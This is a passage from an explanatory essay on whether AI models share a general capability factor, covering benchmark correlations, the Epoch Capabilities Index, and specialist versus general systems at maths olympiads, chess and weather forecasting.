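Suppose that two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with release date and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at:

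0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

This is the one-factor model with the calendar in place of g. If 12 benchmarks were all like this, factor analysis would find a general factor that accounted for 64% of the variance, almost exactly what Ilić and Gignac found. (Release date can't explain much of their own result, since half of their models were less than five months old.)

To remove the effect of date, researchers calculate how far each model's score is above or below what its release date predicts, then correlate those differences. For two benchmarks, this gives:

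adjusted r = (r₁₂ − r₁d × r₂d) / √((1 − r₁d²)(1 − r₂d²))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and r₁d and r₂d are their correlations with date. If the two benchmarks correlated at 0.82 rather than 0.64, the adjusted correlation would be (0.82 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.5. They would have something in common besides the date.

In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each of five benchmarks. Removing this time trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive.

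Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor. After adjusting for release date, the factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is very uncertain, with a plausible range from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Some of Zhu's 96 cases were the same model at different reasoning settings. With one entry per model, the drop was 24 points.

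The adjusted figures may understate a general factor. Newer models are better because they have more data, more computing power and better training methods. If companies were improving a single capacity year by year, adjusting for date would remove much of the evidence for it. Comparing models from the same few months avoids this problem, but there are seldom enough of them.

### Krakauer's rise and fall

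Krakauer's full table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models, released between February 2019 (GPT-2) and the end of 2025. More than half of the entries are missing, because companies stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones. Each analysis therefore uses a much smaller set of models with complete scores.

He divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component in each. The four benchmarks were MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming):

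| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all relied on larger models and more data, so their models improved at everything together. The companies then began to specialise in different things, such as long chains of reasoning, programming and tool use.

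The fall to 64% is suggestive at best, because the last period has only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component chance would produce. With seven models, the first component reached 64% in about one shuffle in 20, and it would do so more often with four. He acknowledges that his result for the last period is only descriptive.

He is more confident in the earlier fall, from 92% to 77% when he added a fifth benchmark. But this compares two groups of seven models. The average correlation among the original four benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.73, and for any one pair a difference of that size is less than one standard error. Averaging over all six pairs reduces the error only a little, because they all involve the same few models.

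Saturation could also cause a fall, because a benchmark no longer separates the best models once they all score close to the maximum. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the score of a model that can solve 95% of such problems will vary by about 1.7 percentage points either way, depending on which problems are in the test. If the best models' real success rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, more than half of the variance in their scores is luck. That would shrink HumanEval's correlation with any other benchmark by about a third, even if no model had specialised.

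Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. The component gave all five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so subtracting it left roughly the difference between each score and the model's average. For each model, these differences must add up to about zero. If they added up to exactly zero and were equally variable on all five benchmarks, their correlations would average exactly −1/4, whether or not models gain one ability at the expense of another.

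Pairs far from that average can still be informative. After the subtraction, MATH correlated at 0.59 with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and GSM8K correlated at 0.53 with HumanEval. These may reflect two real groups of skills, one for hard reasoning and one for carrying out procedures, although 19 models is a small sample for separating them.

### Size and training

In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values inside a model that training adjusts, so the two shared about 29% of their variance. Most of the gain came from the first 10 billion parameters, and further increases helped more gradually.

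Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors mainly measure model size. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. In the public leaderboard scores Kearns used, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the human level.

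Kearns proposes a different model, in which an AI system's size improves several separate capabilities, and test scores reflect those capabilities and measurement error. This model had no dominant factor, and it fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model after adjusting for the number of quantities estimated. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than a rival method based on size. So a strong general factor across AI systems doesn't require a general capability inside each one.

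Unlike the calendar, size can cause a model to perform better. But it could do so in the way that good schooling might, by improving many separate skills at once. Two other features of training could have a similar effect:

- **Training data.** Krakauer warns that models may correlate because they all train on much the same internet text. Text that every model has seen can't produce differences between them. But if one company uses more or better text than another, its model will probably improve in law, French and chemistry together, because the text covers all three.
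- **Targeted training.** Companies train their models for the benchmarks that customers look at. A company that prepares for all of them strengthens the general factor, while one that prepares only for programming weakens it.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A single score can be useful whatever causes the correlations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is meant to make old and new models comparable. No single benchmark suits both, because those that were hard in 2023 are now too easy. Anson Ho and colleagues described the method in 2025 and used it to place 179 models on one scale, drawing on 38 benchmarks.

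The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose a is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. A new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. The two models have no benchmark in common, but a third model took both benchmarks. It scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, which puts it two units above the easy one's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore three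 units harder, and the new model is two units ahead of the old one.

Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. These scores aren't IQs, because they don't compare a model with people.

The method would assign every model a single number even if its abilities were unrelated, so the index is no evidence for a general factor. The index works because the correlations between benchmark scores are high, but it hides differences between models with similar totals. In November 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second component in benchmark scores, which he named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out long tasks with tools but relatively weak at mathematics and at interpreting images.

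Such an index is better for following progress over several years than for choosing between two models released in the same month. Zhu points out that a ranking of models from different dates largely sorts them by date, which doesn't help someone choose between current models.

### Whether human categories fit

Ilić and Gignac had expected the 12 tests to form four groups, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. When they fitted this model, it produced negative variances, which are impossible.

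Their table of correlations shows one reason. They had classed the test about continuing a scene as fluid reasoning, along with two tests of arithmetic reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the arithmetic tests, but at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading. They may just have put the test in the wrong group, but a label that seems reasonable for people can still be a poor guide to which tests correlate for models.

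*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) goes much further and argues that human categories are fundamentally incompatible with language models. The paper marks the same answers in two ways, first accepting only exact matches and then asking an AI judge whether each answer contains the right idea. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175, which Reddy calls a category error in applying human tests to machines.

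Reddy's evidence is poor. Exact matching marks "The capital of France is Paris" as wrong if the expected answer is "Paris", a marking fault that would also penalise a person who answered in a full sentence. In the abstract, Reddy reports that models scored close to zero on knowledge questions under exact matching, and also that they all scored 100%. The results table gives 100% even for models whose answers the judge marked correct only about a quarter of the time, so the marking program probably had an error. The results cover only eight models. Reddy also states as a theorem that a general factor in language models shares no causes with the human one, but doesn't prove it.

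Haznitrama and colleagues provide better evidence for a more modest claim. They gave ten models three tests adapted from human psychology, including puzzles like Raven's matrices in both picture and text versions. People solved about 44% of the text puzzles, compared with 81% of the picture puzzles, while the models generally did better with text. Psychologists use such puzzles to measure fluid reasoning, but a model's score on the picture version may reflect how well it can see more than how well it can reason.

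In a test where they searched boxes for hidden tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. Several models did very badly on the hard picture version even though they received a full record of their moves. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better and worse on the same versions of the tests as people did, matching people about as closely as people match one another.

The models' scores on the picture puzzles were also nearly uncorrelated with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks (r = 0.09), although in people such puzzles are among the better measures of g. But the sample included at most ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7.

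Researchers can still use categories of human ability to choose what to test. But before they call a benchmark a measure of fluid reasoning or working memory in models, they need evidence from models, including which other benchmarks it correlates with.

### Looking inside a model

A general factor across models describes how they differ from one another, so it can't show how any one of them works. A model could have entirely separate machinery for law, chemistry and French, yet a larger version trained on more data might improve at all three, and a group of such models would have a strong general factor. Another model could use the same machinery for everything, but if companies trained copies of it for different specialities, the resulting group could have hardly any general factor.

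AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can record everything that happens inside a model and switch parts of it off. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced some of its answers. When they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same internal features were active each time. Features specific to each language then helped produce the word in that language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did.

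They found similar sharing in arithmetic, a small-scale example of one internal part serving several tasks. A feature that helped to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum, such as when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. However, they said that their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

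Other parts of language models are specialised. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, also in 2025, searched 18 models for units that responded more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, which is how neuroscientists locate the language areas of the brain. Switching these units off badly damaged the models' performance on language tests, while switching off randomly chosen units did not. Only some of the models also had specialised units for reasoning or for understanding other people, so even models of the same general type can organise their abilities differently.

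## Specialist and general AI systems compared

With a fixed budget, developers can train one system on everything, modelled on the breadth of human ability, or a separate system for each domain, modelled on exceptional specialists such as chess champions.

After arguing with Hassabis about whether humans are generally intelligent, LeCun made the case for specialist AI in a paper with three other researchers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) calls human generality an illusion and argues that the field should build the strongest specialists it can.

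### The argument for specialists

One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. They ask whether he is any good at chess, and answer that he is good only by human standards. Carlsen's Elo rating peaked at 2,882, while lists of computer ratings put Stockfish, a free chess program, above 3,600. The Elo system converts a gap in ratings into an expected score per game, with 1 for a win and a half for a draw:

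expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

With a gap of 720 points, Carlsen could expect about 1.6 points from 100 games. (The comparison is rough, because chess programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.)

Chess, an example from LeCun's argument with Hassabis, shows a limit on how well humans can do a single task. It shows little about the breadth of what humans can do, since Stockfish can only play chess. Even if every task had some machine that did it better than a given person, that person could still do more kinds of task than any one of those machines.

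The argument from limited resources is stronger. A system that spends all its training on one task should do that task better than a system that also has to cover unrelated ones. Goldfeder and colleagues compare this to biology, where a species that can survive in many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them.

This holds when budgets are equal, but they seldom are. Suppose a company spends 100 times as much on a general model as anyone would spend on a model for mathematics alone, and 5% of the general model's training goes to mathematics. The general model then gets five times as much mathematical training as the specialist. Companies can spend that much on general models because so many people pay to use them.

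Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, as their main example of what focus can achieve. Its designers chose the data and network structure for that one task. Goldfeder and colleagues think an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would be unlikely to match a specialist at either.

The claim allows an exception for a general system that specialises internally, for instance by sending different tasks to different parts of its network. This exception makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone can say that a successful general system must have specialised internally.

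### Adaptation as a general ability

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new tasks.

That is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI. Most people would call a system generally intelligent if it quickly learned medicine, chess and plumbing and then outperformed people at all of them. The paper notes that its definition is close to Chollet's, but rejects both the word "general" for such an ability and human performance as the yardstick.

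The definition also weakens the argument from limited resources. If no system can be best at every task, no system can be the fastest to learn every task either, because fast learning depends on assumptions that suit some tasks better than others. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only useful tasks, though they don't define "useful". A defender of AGI could also count only useful tasks.

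The case for specialised skill still holds. A general ability to learn can produce specialists, as it does in people, so a company might want a system that can learn almost anything, with many copies each trained to do one thing. This supports combining a general learner with specialised training, which is a much weaker conclusion than rejecting generality.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Specialist and general systems have both attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

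Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports how two specialist systems did on the 2024 olympiad. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 does only geometry. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, and AlphaProof solved three others, including one that only five contestants solved. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

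A fairly general learning method can produce a very narrow system. AlphaProof had trained on 80 million formal problems, and during the contest, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it trained again on variations of the single problem it was trying to solve. Its learning method, AlphaZero, had already mastered chess, shogi and Go. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that generality comes in degrees, citing the same family of algorithms, in which a variant of a Go program broke records in chess.

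General language models replaced specialist systems at the Olympiad in 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the time limit. Google had specially prepared it, though, with extra training on theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions and some tips on Olympiad problems.

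An unreleased OpenAI model also solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's Alexander Wei says in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* that the company did this without any "narrow, task-specific methodology". OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check this.

In 2026 the contest stopped being hard for the best systems. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their AI systems, a result only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that the organisers graded those two entries, whereas an investor who claimed perfect scores for four other models had used AI agents to grade them.

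*AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about general models, because the models tested were commercial products that had finished training before the problems came out. In its maker's ordinary coding tool, Claude Fable 5 scored 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40. A different AI model audited each proof, and three former medallists reviewed the audits.

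| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Graders | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians | Built for formal mathematics and geometry |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Olympiad officials | General model with extra mathematical training |
| 2025 | OpenAI's unreleased model | 35 | Former medallists | General, according to OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu models | 42 each | Olympiad officials | Unclear |
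| 2026 | Three Nemotron models together | 30 | Olympiad officials | One general model and two with extra mathematical training |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 42 | AI audit with human review | General product |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | AI audit with human review | General product |

The Nemotron entry came from the chip company NVIDIA. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, started with a general model and trained two copies further on mathematical proofs. The three models then proposed, checked and improved solutions together. They scored lower than Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, but those may be stronger models to begin with, so the result doesn't show that specialised training failed. In tests before the contest, adding a second version solved problems that the first couldn't, while doubling one version's attempts helped little. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues'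 view that a diverse set of models is useful.

A programming contest provides a closer comparison. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), a model trained for such contests scored 535.4 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics with software adapted to that competition. The same model with more general software averaged 521.7 over five runs, which ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The top human scored 498.3. The adaptation may have helped a little, but the score with it is well within the range of the general runs.

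Some general systems also combine this depth with breadth. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used one workflow to run GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the 2026 science olympiads. It got full marks in mathematics, physics and informatics, and 97.2 out of 100 in chemistry. They had built reference libraries for mathematics and chemistry but thought the model already knew enough physics and informatics. An AI judge marked the physics and chemistry answers and people checked the marks, so the results in those two subjects weren't official.

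General models still have different strengths. *ScienceArena* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 led across four sets of results from 2026, while Gemini models did best across the whole collection of olympiads.

### Research mathematics

A very good teenager can solve Olympiad problems in a few hours. FrontierMath Tier 4, a problem set from Epoch AI, is closer to research. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and had then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Astra also set the record on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so it is not a specialist in mathematics.

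Specialised software can still help such a model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes attempts to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry. GPT-6 Astra failed even with an expert's guidance. Pharos, a system that organises AI agents like a research group, used the same model and found a proof in 20 hours without human help. In another case, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof, while a system that repeatedly generated and checked proofs with GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes.

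Liu works on these systems and chose the cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often the software helps. They suggest that specialisation can lie in how people organise a model's work instead of in the model itself. A mathematician who joins a good research group benefits in much the same way.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says members of the Lean community verified it within a day.

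Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that involved some mathematics beyond his expertise. The project combined a language model, a human specialist and a specialised proof-checker. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so it is unclear how much extra mathematical training it had.

Understanding AI cautions that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. An AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. One likely reason is that computers can check many mathematical answers and run programs to test them, but they can't check a wedding plan in the same way. A company can therefore let a model practise on millions of mathematical and coding problems without paying people to mark its answers.

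### Where specialists still lead

The gap between specialist and general systems is clearest in chess. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's data-science site, held a chess tournament for general language models. OpenAI's o3 won, and Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed that its rating was about 1,200, the level of a casual player. Newer models are probably much better, but to match Stockfish they would need a rating about 2,400 points above his estimate for o3.

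The type of network that language models use can play chess well. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained one on 10 million chess games, using evaluations of the positions from the chess engine Stockfish. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, without searching ahead as Stockfish does. So general models could probably play far better if companies devoted more of their training to chess, but few customers would pay for that.

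Specialist systems also dominate weather forecasting. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records. It beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. The European weather centre that ran the conventional system put its own specialised AI model into regular use in February 2025. These models work with temperature, wind and pressure values at points around the globe, whereas language models learn mostly from text.

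Specialist AI systems with broader training sometimes outperform narrower ones. Microsoft's Aurora, described in *Nature* in 2025, trained on many kinds of weather and climate data before learning particular tasks. It matched or beat the standard specialised system on 74% of measures of air pollution and 86% of measures of ocean waves.

AlphaFold has also become broader. The original predicted the shapes of proteins, while AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It was more accurate than many tools built for only one of those combinations. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence for specializing in molecules, but rather poor evidence for specializing as narrowly as possible.

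A general model can use a specialist that outperforms it. For example, a language model with access to a computer can run Stockfish and report its move, while keeping its other abilities, such as its knowledge of French. Whether the combined system counts as good at chess depends on whether the test allows tools, but this doesn't matter to someone who just wants the best move.

### When joint training helps and when it harms

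Goldfeder and colleagues warn of negative transfer, when training on one task makes a system worse at another. A tiny example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has one adjustable value, w. Task A goes best when w is 1 and task B when w is 3, and the error on each task is the squared distance from its best value. Joint training looks for the w that minimises:

(w − 1)² + (w − 3)²

The answer is w = 2, which gives an error of 1 on each task. Two separate models, or one larger model with room for two values, would have no error. But if both tasks need the same w and the examples of each are noisy, joint training gives the model twice as much data for estimating it.

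Researchers have found both effects in language models. In 2023, Tyler Chang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small models covering over 250 languages. For languages with little available text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the language itself. The benefit was greatest when the added languages had similar grammar.

Chang and colleagues found that language models did worse in languages with plenty of text when they were also trained on other languages. Adding too much text in other languages also hurt performance in languages with little text. The likely reason is limited capacity, since the largest of these models had only 45 million parameters.

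Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues tested whether larger models have less trouble, also in 2023. They ran more than 250 training experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and computer code. For a model that learns two kinds of data, their results fitted this formula:

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. C is the maximum amount the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms represent the harm from competition, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. A, B, α and β depend on which two kinds of data the model learns.

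Suppose C is 0.10, and there is so much data that the last term hardly matters. If A/N^α is 0.20 for a model with 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size, then:

| Parameters | Help | Harm | Effect of joint training on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 worse |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.10 | None |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 better |

These numbers are invented, but Aghajanyan and colleagues checked the real formula by training a model with 30 billion parameters on speech and text together. It did better than comparable models trained on only speech or only text.

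Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025) also found that model size matters. They ran 774 training experiments in many languages, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They estimated that covering twice as many languages at the same quality requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then needs only 83% as much text as before (1.66 / 2), so on balance, training on one language helps the model learn the others.

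A model's training method can matter as much as the subject it is trained on. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one language model on mathematics alone. Those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at other tasks, while those trained by generating their own solutions and being rewarded for correct answers tended to improve at other tasks too.

This looks like the far transfer that experiments on chess and music lessons have mostly failed to find in people. But the model had already been trained on text about a huge range of subjects, so practice in mathematics may have led it to use that knowledge more carefully. It would be more surprising if a model trained only on mathematics became better at law.

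### Mixture-of-experts models

Goldfeder and colleagues see one common design as an acknowledgement that generality has limits. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several smaller networks called experts. A router chooses which experts process each token, which is a word or part of a word. The output of such a layer is:

output = Σ g_i E_i(x)

Here x is the model's current representation of the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is the weight the router gives that expert. Most weights are zero. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. If the router's two highest scores are 2 and 1, those experts get weights of e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27.

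The main benefit is less computation per token. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them on any one token, so it can store a lot of knowledge without using all of it at every step.

Nobody assigns subjects such as law or chemistry to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, although the name suggests such a division. The router and the experts learn together. Builders also usually penalise a model for using its experts unevenly, which discourages it from developing a chemistry expert that would go unused most of the time.

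Mistral's researchers found no obvious difference between the experts Mixtral used for biology papers and those it used for philosophy papers. The choice of experts seemed to depend more on the form of the text than on its subject. For example, the indentation in computer code often went to the same experts. OLMoE, a 2024 model with 64 experts per layer, did show clearer specialisation for some kinds of text, such as scientific papers and code.

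Routing proves only that a model uses different parts of its network for different tokens. To establish that one of these parts is a chemistry expert, researchers would need to show that the model routes chemistry text to it unusually often, and that switching it off harms the model's performance in chemistry much more than in other subjects.

### Many services or a country of geniuses

Whole systems can also specialise. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services. Each would have a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, but together they could do almost anything. Some would develop new services when people needed them.

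Drexler's system would have enormous breadth without one all-purpose agent. It might still contain something like a single capacity, because the services that develop other services would need to be able to learn about any domain. Both his proposal and that of Goldfeder and colleagues give users specialist systems and rely on a general ability to produce those specialists.

Companies have since moved partly in the opposite direction: one language model now translates, summarises and programs, tasks that used to need separate software. But Drexler was right that dividing up the work is useful. In Zhang and colleagues' workflow, one session of a model writes a solution, and another reviews it without seeing the first session's private reasoning. The specialists here are the same general model in different roles, and a separate program checks formal proofs.

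Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Millions of copies of one model would work at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.

Amodei asks for each copy of the AI to have top expertise in most fields. People who are exceptional in one field seldom reach the same level in a second, and probably nobody has reached it in five unrelated fields. A country of human geniuses wouldn't need anyone with that breadth, since its biologists could talk to its mathematicians.

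Amodei also suggests that groups of copies could have extra training for particular tasks. Unlike Drexler's specialists, these would all start with the same broad expertise. A copy that specialised in cancer could notice that a problem was really about statistics, and would already know enough to work on it.

Current systems support part of Amodei's picture. General models have reached exceptional depth in mathematics and programming, and they cover nearly every subject to some extent. They haven't shown the same depth in most other fields, where success is harder to check and a good test may take years.

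### Human limits that machines escape

People specialise partly because they run out of time. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 50 years would get through about 2.2 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 5,000 times as many.

The burden of knowledge is much lighter for a machine than for a person. A company can train a model on several fields at once by adding more computers. It can also copy the trained model in seconds, whereas each new generation of people has to start learning from the beginning.

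Human careers are a poor guide to how specialised an AI system has to be. Ramanujan had to choose between mathematics and his other subjects because his time was limited, whereas a company can often avoid such a choice for its AI model by paying for a larger one.

Other limits still favour specialists. Larger models cost more to run, so a hospital with a million X-rays to read may prefer a small model that only reads X-rays. Good data is also scarcer in some fields than in others. Models can learn from trillions of words of text, but only about 200,000 protein structures had been determined experimentally when AlphaFold 3 came out, and some diseases have only a few dozen known patients.

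Amodei lists several things that greater intelligence can't speed up much. Cells and animals can only grow so fast, and a trial testing whether a drug extends life by five years has to follow patients for about that long.
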